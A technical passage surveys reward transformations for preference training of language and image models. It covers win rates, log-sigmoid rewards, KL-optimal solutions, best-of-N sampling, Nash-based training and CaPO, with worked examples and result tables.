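It is unclear how often reward models make errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a language model with Starling 7B, a public reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string for 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. A KL penalty of any normal strength would prevent this, so the bound is mainly a precaution for reward models like this one.

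Bounding the reward can also make training more stable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the average of σ(r − r_ref) over a set of reference responses, which is a soft win rate. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward. They argue that very large rewards make the critic's task harder, and that the critic's errors then cause overly large updates to the model.

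After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw rewards beat the starting model in only 0.1% of an AI judge's comparisons, adjusted for length, while the model trained on soft win rates beat it in 70.8%. Clipping the scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean also failed completely, perhaps because those limits could rise along with the scores. The soft win rate made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, so these results may not apply to the many image models trained that way.

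A fixed cap has a different weakness, since it gives every output above the cap the same reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared a cap with the raw reward and with their sigmoid reward, which flattens out gradually so that better answers still earn slightly more. They tested each with two methods of steering a language model. With the first method, answers averaged 3.29 for the cap, 3.26 for the raw reward and 3.40 for the sigmoid. With the second, the averages were 2.96, 3.10 and 3.37.

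### An earlier version with a log-sigmoid

The case for compressing high scores predates most work on win-rate training for images. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by defining a response as "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They want the trained model to produce each response in proportion to its probability under the reference model multiplied by its chance of being good. With the KL penalty, the reward that achieves this is the logarithm of that chance:

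u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference response to prompt x.

They illustrate the effect with two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. But the raw scores differ by 2.3 points, so at β = 1, optimal training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. With the transformed reward, that factor is only 1.01.

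The win probability itself, without the logarithm, gives the same factor of 1.01, but the two rewards differ for bad responses. If two responses beat the reference 1% and 0.1% of the time, the log-sigmoid reward favours the first by a factor of 10, whereas the win probability favours it by only 1.01. The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit but no lower limit, so it keeps pushing the model away from its worst outputs.

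A reference that is too weak makes the reward flatten out while responses still need to improve, and one that is too strong leaves the reward nearly the same as the raw score. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the responses' scores as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that."

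The log-sigmoid also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed raw scores are equal, because a very high score on one quality makes up for a poor one on the other. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. If the two judgements are independent, this product is the chance that a response beats the reference on both qualities. Averaging the win probabilities, as Lee and colleagues do for images, also favours the balanced response, by 0.90 to 0.72.

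The researchers trained a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, using PPO with many strengths of the KL penalty. They measured progress with a larger reward model and with a separate language model as judge. For both helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, by both measures. At similar divergences, it led to fewer very low and very high scores. The models also relied less on two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

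For the combined goal, the baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. The sum of the transformed rewards did better, both in training and in choosing the best of up to 191 samples. Choosing among samples involves little reward hacking, so the researchers attribute that gain mainly to the better way of combining the rewards. In training, the lead grew much larger as the models moved further from their starting point.

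The benefit required both parts of the transformation. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected for an offset. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction gave worse results than the raw reward.

Later PPO experiments by Fu and colleagues were less favourable to the log-sigmoid reward. The model trained with it won 47.6% of comparisons with the starting model, which was far better than with the raw reward but slightly worse than no preference training. The transformation also failed to prevent reward hacking, which shows that limiting high rewards is not always enough, although this comparison covers only one small model and one data set.

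### Systematic bias

A bias is an error that consistently favours the same kind of output, such as dark or oversaturated images. The conversion keeps the order of the scores, so an image that the reward model wrongly ranks first for a prompt stays first. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly defective one. A popular predictor of aesthetic ratings gave the defective image the higher score in 118 of them. In those 118 pairs, the defective image wins a hard comparison and has a win probability above 0.5 in a soft one.

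Biases of this kind affect what models learn. When Hong and colleagues trained an image model on HPS, it produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Training on an object detector's scores produced simple scenes with the objects in plain view. Both models drew distorted or duplicated objects. A model trained on the two rewards together did too, although its scores on other measures were more stable.

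The conversion can still limit how far a bias pushes the model. Suppose each extra step of saturation adds one point to an image's raw reward, and the image starts level with a fixed comparison pool. Over four steps, its win probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, so the first step adds 0.23 and the fourth only 0.03. The model still learns to oversaturate, but the incentive to go further soon weakens. This may be why the log-sigmoid reward reduced list-making in the earlier experiments without changing which responses the reward model preferred.

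This limit holds only if the pool stays the same. If the pool consists of other images from the model being trained, those images also become more saturated during training, and the most saturated image in each group continues to win.

Even so, *Pref-GRPO* offers some evidence that win rates within a group can reduce the effects of a bias. Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on scores from UnifiedReward, and its images gradually became unnaturally dark. When they converted the same scores into win rates within each group, the images darkened much less. The order within each group was the same under both rewards, so the preference for dark images was still there. The images may have darkened less because win rates limit the influence of the few images with unusually high scores. The same study found that reversing 10% of comparisons at random did little harm, but random reversals don't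 favour any style, so this result isn't evidence about bias.

Correcting a bias requires information that the original scores lack. Hong and colleagues asked a vision-language model a question about unrealistic defects, and improved the question's wording automatically using about 200 example images. The resulting reward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, while HPS did so in 108. Adding this reward to HPS in training raised the realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

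### Methods that use more information about noise

AI judges can grade very inconsistently. In *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026), a language model graded eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and it graded every answer 16 times. The paper measures agreement between the 16 rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.61, well below the 0.9 that the paper considers necessary for stable training. Some answers received grades as far apart as 2 and 10.

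Ordinal decomposition replaces each grade with yes-or-no results for whether the grade is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It calculates a separate advantage for each threshold and adds them up. The aim is to stop one wrong grade from distorting the advantages of the whole group.

Suppose four answers deserve a 7 and four deserve a 6. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1. If the judge mistakenly gives one of the 6s a 1, the group's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.9, and the gap between the 7s and the remaining 6s falls from 2 to 0.53. With ordinal decomposition, four answers still pass the threshold of 7 and four still fail it, so the gap stays at 2 before any later rescaling. The misgraded answer is still wrongly penalized, because it fails five thresholds that it should have passed.

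Hard win rates provide similar protection. If ties count as half a win, the gap between the 7s and the correctly graded 6s falls only from 0.57 to 0.50. Unlike hard win rates, ordinal decomposition can give each threshold its own weight. Patel and colleagues give more weight to thresholds that about half the group passes, and less to those that nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail.

Across two language models and two ways of calculating advantages, the best version improved the average of three benchmarks by a modest 1.5% to 3.3%. In one setting, ordinal decomposition with a single grade per answer reached a win rate of 57.2%, while the standard method reached only 54.6% using the most common of 16 grades. Repeated grading still helped ordinal decomposition, raising its win rate to 59.8% with 32 grades.

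Uncertainty penalties go further by using an estimate of how reliable each score is, such as the disagreement between several reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from the average score μ and its standard deviation s:

cautious reward = μ − s² / (2β).

The formula is exact if the uncertainty about the score follows a normal distribution. For simplicity, the researchers use the same β to set both the KL penalty and the degree of caution. Their more general formula approaches the average score when β is very large and the lowest score from any reward model when β is close to zero.

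Unlike a win rate, this penalty can change the order of two samples. Suppose image A has an average score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1, and image B has an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.5, the cautious rewards are 1.0 for A and 1.46 for B, so B ranks higher. A win rate calculated from the average scores always puts A ahead, however much the reward models disagree about it. A developer could also apply the penalty first and then convert the adjusted scores into win rates.

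The uncertainty is hard to estimate well. With five reward models, the estimate of s² typically has an error of about 71%, and at small β the formula can give a reward below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues present only theory, so they do not show how well the penalty works in practice. The penalty also depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If they all overrate oversaturated images, they will give similar scores, and the penalty will be small.

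## Which model each objective favours

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, a formula for the model that perfect training would produce. Putting raw rewards and then win rates into this formula shows how far each would move the reference model, and toward which outputs.

### The optimal model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the model π whose outputs y have the highest average of

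r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Now define another model, π*, by multiplying each output's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The normalising constant Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. Solving this equation for π_ref and substituting the result into the objective gives

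β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible model.

The reward r can be a raw score, a soft win rate or a hard win rate. With hard win rates and continuous scores, the win rates u of the reference model's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Z is the average of e^(u/β) over that range, which is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. An output at the very top then becomes 10 times as likely as under the reference model, one at the median becomes about a fifteenth as likely, and all outputs below the 77th percentile become less likely.

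With raw rewards, Z differs between prompts and depends heavily on rare high scores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10^40 samples if the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1. Their training method uses hard win rates to avoid this problem.

### How far each reward moves the model

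Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the win rate and KL divergence of the best model under hard win rates. With c = 1/β,

win rate = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1)),

KL divergence = c × win rate − log((e^c − 1) / c).

At β = 0.1, the model beats the reference model 90% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1.30 nats.

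The effect of training on raw rewards depends on how the reference model's scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation s, multiplying each output's probability by e^(r/β) and renormalizing raises the mean score by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference model is then s²/(2β²), and the chance of outscoring a reference output is Φ(s/(β√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

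The table gives the win rate and KL divergence for prompts with three score spreads. The win rates depend only on which output has the higher score, and the soft win rates are approximate.

| Standard deviation of scores | Raw reward, β = 1 | Soft win rate, β = 0.1 | Hard win rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 at 0.005 nats | 0.57 at 0.03 nats | 0.90 at 1.30 nats |
| 1 | 0.76 at 0.5 nats | 0.87 at 1.1 nats | 0.90 at 1.30 nats |
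| 3 | 0.98 at 4.5 nats | 0.90 at 1.3 nats | 0.90 at 1.30 nats |

Training on raw rewards moves the model most on prompts where the scores are most spread out. At a spread of 3, the average score rises by three standard deviations, so the reference model would match or beat a typical output of the new model about once in 740 attempts. A reward model's training data also contains the fewest examples with scores this high.

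Training on hard win rates moves the model equally far on every prompt, which doesn't help when the outputs are all equally good. For a prompt such as "a plain white square", the scores may differ only because of noise, but the model still moves by 1.30 nats. Its win rate rises to 0.90 according to the reward model but stays at 0.50 according to people. Training on soft win rates avoids most of this movement if the reward model gives such images nearly equal scores.

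Training on hard win rates produces the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Suppose the reward spread is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. Training on raw rewards at β = 1 uses an average of 2.5 nats and reaches an average win rate of 0.87. Training on hard win rates with β near 0.03 uses 2.5 nats on every prompt and reaches 0.97. But the raw score rises by an average of 5 points with raw rewards and only about 4.1 with hard win rates. Each model does better on the measure it was trained on, so we can't tell from this comparison which one people would prefer.

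### The link to best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling improves outputs without any training. A developer draws N samples from the reference model, scores them and keeps the highest. An output with hard win rate u is kept only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be that output, so best-of-N returns it with N × u^(N−1) times its probability under the reference model.

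From this, Gui and colleagues obtain a win rate of N/(N + 1) and a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N. Best-of-9 therefore has a win rate of 0.90 at 1.31 nats, almost the same as a model trained on hard win rates at β = 0.1. At equal KL divergence, best-of-N is never more than one percentage point below the highest possible win rate, and the gap is largest at N = 2.

The formula for the KL divergence assumes that the same output never comes up twice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier work treated the formula as exact, although it is only an upper bound. If the reference model has just two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws, but the formula gives 1.31 nats for nine samples.

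Best-of-N is also the exact optimum for a slightly different reward, r = log u with β = 1/(N − 1), because e^(r/β) then equals u^(N−1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train a language model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N sampling produces in N. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the same objective by minimising the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-N distribution. N replaces β as the setting that controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model. At N = 1 the two are identical, and as N grows the trained model concentrates on the single highest-scoring output.

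The logarithm mainly affects bad outputs. An output at the 10th percentile becomes about 800 times rarer under the plain win rate at β = 0.1, and about 11 million times rarer under best-of-9. Both models produce it so seldom that their overall win rates barely differ. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this strong pressure against bad outputs, together with the reliance on ranks alone, makes the reward harder to hack.

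When u is close to 1, log u is close to u − 1, so the plain and logarithmic rewards are almost the same apart from a constant. As β shrinks, the best model puts nearly all its probability on values of u near 1, so the two objectives lead to nearly the same model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre prove a similar result for a broad class of increasing functions that stay finite at u = 1.

### A family of transformations

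The same approach covers rewards based on preference probabilities. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) define a family of objectives that average Ψ(p) over opponents and subtract the KL penalty. Here p is the probability that people prefer the model's output to an opponent's, and Ψ is an increasing function. When Ψ(p) = p, the reward is the soft win rate. They derive IPO from this objective.

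When Ψ is the logit, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the result under the Bradley–Terry model is raw reward minus a constant, because the logit is the inverse of the sigmoid. The table shows how much the reward rises when p increases by 0.01 from different starting points.

| Function | Objective | From 0.01 to 0.02 | From 0.50 to 0.51 | From 0.98 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | IPO's starting point | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
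| log(p/(1 − p)) | Raw reward under Bradley–Terry | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| log p | Best-of-N distillation, with the win rate as p | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The logit gives an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 almost 18 times the weight of an improvement from 0.50 to 0.51. Few developers would deliberately choose this weighting. Someone who wants to produce the preferred output as often as possible should value both improvements equally.

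If people always prefer A to B, the logit makes the KL penalty useless. Because p is 1, the difference in scores must be infinite, so the best model never produces B, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can easily happen by chance in a small data set. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them vote, all three choose A about half the time. With Ψ(p) = p, the penalty still works. If the opponent produces A and B equally often, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so at β = 1 the best model multiplies the odds of A over B by only 1.65.

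This problem affects DPO more than ordinary training on raw rewards. A reward model never reaches infinite scores because developers regularise it and stop its training early. Its scores therefore understate the most lopsided preferences, which helps the KL penalty keep the trained model close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Best-of-N distillation doesn't quite belong to the family, because it takes the logarithm after averaging over opponents. Suppose an output beats half its opponents with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The logarithm of its average win rate is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20. With hard comparisons, the order is crucial because a loss scores 0, so a single loss would make the average of the logarithms minus infinity.

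### The case for win rates as the only measure

According to Zhang and Ranganath's theorem, win rates are the only measures that meet two conditions. They rise with people's preferences, and they weight cases by how often they occur. The proof starts with one prompt, one possible output and one possible opponent. By the first condition, the measure must then equal h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the output to the opponent and h is an increasing function. Every other situation is a mixture of such cases, and the second condition requires the value of a mixture to be the weighted average of its parts. The measure is therefore an average of h(p), which makes it a win rate. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second condition, because a model can rank every stored pair correctly while mostly producing terrible outputs that appear in none of them.

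The function h plays the same role as Ψ, so the theorem allows raw reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem excludes the logarithm of the average win rate, because that is not a weighted average over opponents. But training on this logarithm gives a model whose win rate is within a percentage point of the best possible, so breaking the second condition can evidently be harmless.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that the choice of h doesn't matter if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty. An output with a higher score then has a higher win probability against every opponent, so the best model for any h produces only the highest-scoring outputs and has the highest win rate against every possible opponent.

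This result depends on both assumptions, so it doesn't show that raw rewards and win rates are interchangeable in practice. With a KL penalty, the two rewards lead to different models, as the table of score spreads shows. A model trained without the penalty would produce the same top-scoring picture every time, along with whatever errors led the reward model to rank it first.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which other restrictions have the same effect. Three answers have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The generative model must produce the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. Choosing the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives an average score of 0.73, while always choosing the third gives 0.69. But the third answer beats this mixture 50.5% of the time, so the model with the highest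 average score is not the one with the highest win rate.

The choice of h can also matter without any restriction if the Bradley–Terry model fails. Suppose picture A beats half its opponents 99% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, while picture D beats all of them 70% of the time. D has the higher average probability, 0.70 to 0.645, but A has the higher average logit, 1.87 to 0.85, because near-certain wins have large logits. Preference data alone can't determine which picture is better.

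The theory more strongly supports a different distinction between methods: whether they maximise a win rate directly or use a substitute loss. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss can come with a worse model. In their example, the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and people prefer the first answer most and the third least. One trained model gives the answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first model has the lower DPO loss (0.59 versus 0.64), but its win rate is about a percentage point lower and its KL divergence from the reference model is slightly higher. The same criticism applies to IPO, even though its derivation starts from a win rate.

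Imitating the preferred output in each pair has a different limit. Zhang and Ranganath prove that when both outputs come from the starting model, the resulting win rate is 0.5 plus twice the variance of the outputs' average win probabilities. If every comparison has a certain winner, with no ties, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3, the same as best-of-2. If people are indifferent between all the outputs, the win rate does not improve.

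None of this shows that the plain win rate is the best objective. No choice of h was consistently best in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments.

### Strength of preference and a flattening signal

Gui and colleagues start from the view that preference data reveal only the order of outputs. On this view, hard win rates can't be faulted for discarding the strength of people's preferences, because the data don't contain it. Any increasing function of the scores would also fit the data equally well, so average scores would have no fixed meaning. Suppose one model always scores 2, and another scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but squaring the scores gives the second the higher average, 4.5 to 4. Hard win rates don't change, because squaring keeps these scores in the same order.

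This reply is too strong for data in which people disagree. If 55% of people choose the first picture in one pair and 95% in another, the data do contain information about the size of the gap, and soft win rates keep it.

However, neither soft win rates nor Bradley–Terry scores measure how strongly people prefer one picture to another. Suppose 95% of people slightly prefer a brighter picture, and 95% strongly prefer a picture without a deformed hand. In both cases the win probability is 0.95 and the score gap is 2.9. Going back to raw rewards doesn't solve this, so a developer would need other data, such as ratings of how serious a defect is.

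Another objection is that the training signal flattens once the model's outputs beat nearly everything from the reference model. This helps limit reward hacking but also rewards real improvements less.

Sessa and colleagues deal with this by training toward best-of-2 of an anchor model, replacing the anchor with the trained model, and repeating. Best-of-2 of a best-of-2 model is the same as best-of-4 of the original, so five perfect rounds amount to best-of-32. The resulting model beats the original 97% of the time, but each round targets a win rate of only 2/3 against the current anchor, where comparisons still distinguish good outputs from better ones.

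The drawback is that the model can keep moving away from where it started. Five rounds take it 2.5 nats from the original model, although each round moves it only 0.19 nats. A KL penalty toward the latest anchor does not prevent this, so a developer also needs to limit the number of rounds or add a penalty toward the original model.

### Circular preferences and moving opponents

In the earlier example of circular preferences, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. Without a KL penalty, the best response to a model that always produces B is to always produce A. If the new model then becomes the opponent, the best response is to always produce C, and the best response to that is B again. Training against a fixed opponent rewards whatever beats that opponent, and repeatedly updating the opponent can make the model cycle endlessly.

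Munos and colleagues propose finding the model with the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent. This model playing against itself forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the example, the model produces A, B and C a third of the time each and has a win rate of 0.5 against every opponent.

The paper also describes a population with three groups. The first always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Suppose the first group makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each. A reward model trained on equally common answers gives answer 1 a slightly higher score than the rest, so a model that maximises the score always produces answer 1. If the first group grows to just over a third, the model always produces answer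 2 instead. The Nash equilibrium changes gradually as the group sizes change. When the first group is 30%, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.35 each for answers 1 and 2 and 0.30 for answer 3.

The example leaves out the KL penalty, so it overstates the problem with ordinary training. Against a pool of equally common answers, the average win rates of answers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.508, 0.492 and 0.500. At β = 0.1, a win-rate reward multiplies the ratio of answer 1's probability to answer 2's by only 1.18, so it doesn't cause a sudden switch either. Without the penalty, training on win rates against this fixed pool would also lead to answer 1 every time. Converting scores to win rates isn't enough to produce the more balanced solution, which comes from letting the opponent adapt.

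Munos and colleagues give each player a KL penalty to keep both near the reference model, and they prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of itself and the reference model. In a simplified setting where the probability of each output can change independently, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the model shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

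A moving opponent can't reveal circular preferences if the comparisons come from a reward model that gives each output a single score. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in this case, repeated best-of-N leads to an equilibrium of a game in which each player's reward is the logarithm of its outputs' win rates against the other player's. Without a KL penalty, that equilibrium also solves the ordinary win-rate game, and the solutions to both games produce only the highest-scoring outputs, as maximising the raw reward would. The moving opponent still keeps the training signal from flattening, but making the result fairer to people who disagree requires a judge that compares outputs directly.

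Munos and colleagues compared training against fixed and moving opponents on a text summarisation task, using the language model PaLM 2 Large for evaluation. A model trained against the fixed reference model beat it in 94.3% of comparisons. A model trained against itself beat the reference model in 98.3% and the model trained with the fixed opponent in 78.9%. A model trained against a mixture of itself and a little of the reference model beat the purely self-trained model in 59.2%.

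Circular preferences are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the fixed-opponent model did worse even against the opponent it had trained to beat. A flattening signal would fit this pattern, but so would poorly chosen training settings, since the researchers used the same untuned settings for all the game-based methods. A model trained on raw rewards also beat the fixed-opponent model in 85.2% of comparisons, but it learned from a separate reward model, so the difference may not come from the objective.

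## Training image models offline on win-rate differences

In offline training, a developer generates and scores a fixed set of images before training starts. Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), which Lee and colleagues developed, converts the scores into soft win rates and trains the model to match the differences between them. In their experiments, CaPO does better than DPO and IPO on almost every measure. However, none of those experiments trains a model on raw scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the win rates.

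### From prompts to a loss

Lee and colleagues take 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts for image models. The base model generates 16 images for each prompt, a reward model scores them all, and each image receives a soft win rate against the other 15. The researchers also tried 8 and 32 images per prompt and chose 16 as a good balance between compute and quality.

With a single reward, training uses only the images with the highest and lowest win rates. The other 14 are used only for comparison.

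The loss follows from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which in logarithmic form is

β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β × log Z.

The normalising constant Z is the same for every image of a prompt, so subtracting one image's equation from another's cancels it. For the best model, β times the gap between two images' log ratios therefore equals the gap between their rewards. CaPO turns this condition into a regression:

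loss = [(u⁺ − u⁻) − β × (R⁺ − R⁻)]²,

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the soft win rates of the better and worse image, and R⁺ and R⁻ stand in for their log ratios, which are infeasible to compute exactly.

To calculate R, the training program adds random noise to the image and has both the trained model and the reference model predict that noise. R is positive if the trained model's prediction is closer, and its size depends on the difference between the two models' squared errors.

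If the two win rates are 0.81 and 0.10, the target gap is 0.71. At β = 500, one of the values Lee and colleagues tried for the image model SDXL, the loss is zero when R⁺ − R⁻ is about 0.0014. The loss rises again if R⁺ − R⁻ exceeds that value, so training does not keep widening the difference between the two images.

The method matches the theory only approximately. The condition concerns R averaged over all noise levels, but the loss squares the error separately for each random draw of noise. The condition should also hold for every pair of images the model could produce, but training covers only the extremes. The DPO and IPO versions in the same experiments make the same two approximations.

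### What changes when the target varies

For diffusion models, Lee and colleagues write IPO's loss as the same squared error, but with a fixed target of 1 in place of u⁺ − u⁻. Suppose the 16 images for "a plain white square" have soft win rates between 0.48 and 0.52. CaPO's target is then 0.04, but IPO's is still 1, the same as for a prompt with both excellent and terrible images. DPO has no target. Like CaPO, *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) replaces the label "better" or "worse" with an estimate of how much two images differ in quality.

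With a single reward, converting the scores to soft win rates changes only the target. The same two images form the pair, because soft win rates keep the order of the scores.

With hard win rates, even the target would be the same for every prompt. Without ties, the best of the 16 images beats all the others and gets 1, and the worst gets 0, so the gap is always 1. CaPO with hard win rates is therefore the same as IPO, so comparing CaPO with IPO tests soft win rates against hard ones.

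For some rewards, CaPO is also close to training on raw scores. One CaPO model beat SDXL in 79.2% of comparisons judged by VILA, the reward model for attractiveness, although its average VILA score was only 0.39 points higher. If the scores for each prompt are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about a third of a point, and the best and worst of 16 images differ by about 1.2 points. The sigmoid is almost a straight line over that range, so the win-rate gap is about 0.27 times the raw gap. Training on the raw scores with β nearly four times as large should produce almost the same model.

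### Results with one reward

Lee and colleagues trained SDXL separately on three rewards: MPS for general preference, VQAScore for agreement with the prompt, and VILA. They then used all three reward models to compare each trained model with the original. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Trained on | Method | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | DPO | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
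| MPS | IPO | 56.8 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| MPS | CaPO | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 |
| VQAScore | DPO | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| VQAScore | IPO | 53.1 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| VQAScore | CaPO | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| VILA | DPO | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |
| VILA | IPO | 53.3 | 48.5 | 76.1 |
| VILA | CaPO | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 |

In all three cases, CaPO had the highest win rate on the reward used for training, 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points above the better of the other two methods. In the same experiment with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M), its lead was 2.2 to 3.2 points. Across both models, CaPO came first in 16 of 18 comparisons.

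Training on VILA pushed the win rate against the original model below 50% on VQAScore, which measures how well images follow the prompt. This happened with all three methods because VILA does not take the prompt into account. CaPO lost the least on VQAScore and gained the most on VILA, but its training target could not supply the information about the prompt that VILA lacks.

Lee and colleagues also ran GenEval on CaPO models trained on all three rewards. This benchmark checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The overall score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for SD3-M. SDXL improved most on counting, from 0.39 to 0.48, while its position score stayed at 0.15. These results are useful evidence because GenEval is not one of the training rewards. However, the researchers report no GenEval scores for DPO or IPO, so the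 gains could come from the generated images or the rewards rather than the win-rate targets.

Another experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the training objective. Diffusion-DPO, the original adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, trained SDXL on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, a public data set of image pairs. Lee and colleagues generated 16 new images with SDXL for each of the same 58,000 prompts and used PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, to choose the best and worst. They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another with CaPO.

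| Average score | Diffusion-DPO, human choices | DPO, generated pairs | CaPO, generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.71 | 22.74 | 22.83 |
| MPS | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.71 |
| VQAScore | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.838 |
| VILA | 6.049 | 6.074 | 6.141 |

Replacing the human choices with generated pairs made little difference under DPO and lowered VQAScore. Switching from DPO to CaPO on the generated pairs raised all four scores. The improvement over Diffusion-DPO therefore seems to come mostly from the objective, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the squared loss from that of the variable target.

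### Several rewards on one scale

Win rates are more obviously useful for combining rewards, because reward models' scores can have very different ranges. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured the spread of scores on individual prompts during training. On one prompt, the standard deviation was 0.09 for ICT, a measure of how well an image matches its text, and 0.0006 for HP, a model of human preference. If a developer adds these scores, HP has almost no influence.

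Soft win rates do not solve this on their own, because the plain sigmoid turns an HP gap of 0.0006 into a win probability of 0.50015. HP's influence depends on the multiplier the developer applies to its scores before the sigmoid.

Averaging win rates is therefore also a choice of weights. Even if every reward has the same spread, an equal average gives a gain of 0.1 in attractiveness the same weight as a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness to the prompt. It also counts a quality twice when two rewards measure it. Lee and colleagues found that training on MPS raised VILA scores too, because attractiveness is a large part of general preference. An average of MPS, VILA and VQAScore therefore favours attractive images over faithful ones, even though the three weights are equal.

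Averaging win rates also lets a high win rate on one reward make up for a low one on another. The log-sigmoid reward of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also allows this, but to a lesser extent.

### Choosing pairs from Pareto frontiers

With several rewards, there may be no single best image. Lee and colleagues therefore choose training pairs using Pareto dominance. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The upper frontier contains the images that no other image dominates, and the lower frontier contains those that dominate no other image. They leave out any image on both frontiers, then pair a random image from the upper frontier with a random one from the lower for training.

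For example, four images might have these soft win rates on two rewards:

| Image | MPS | VQAScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
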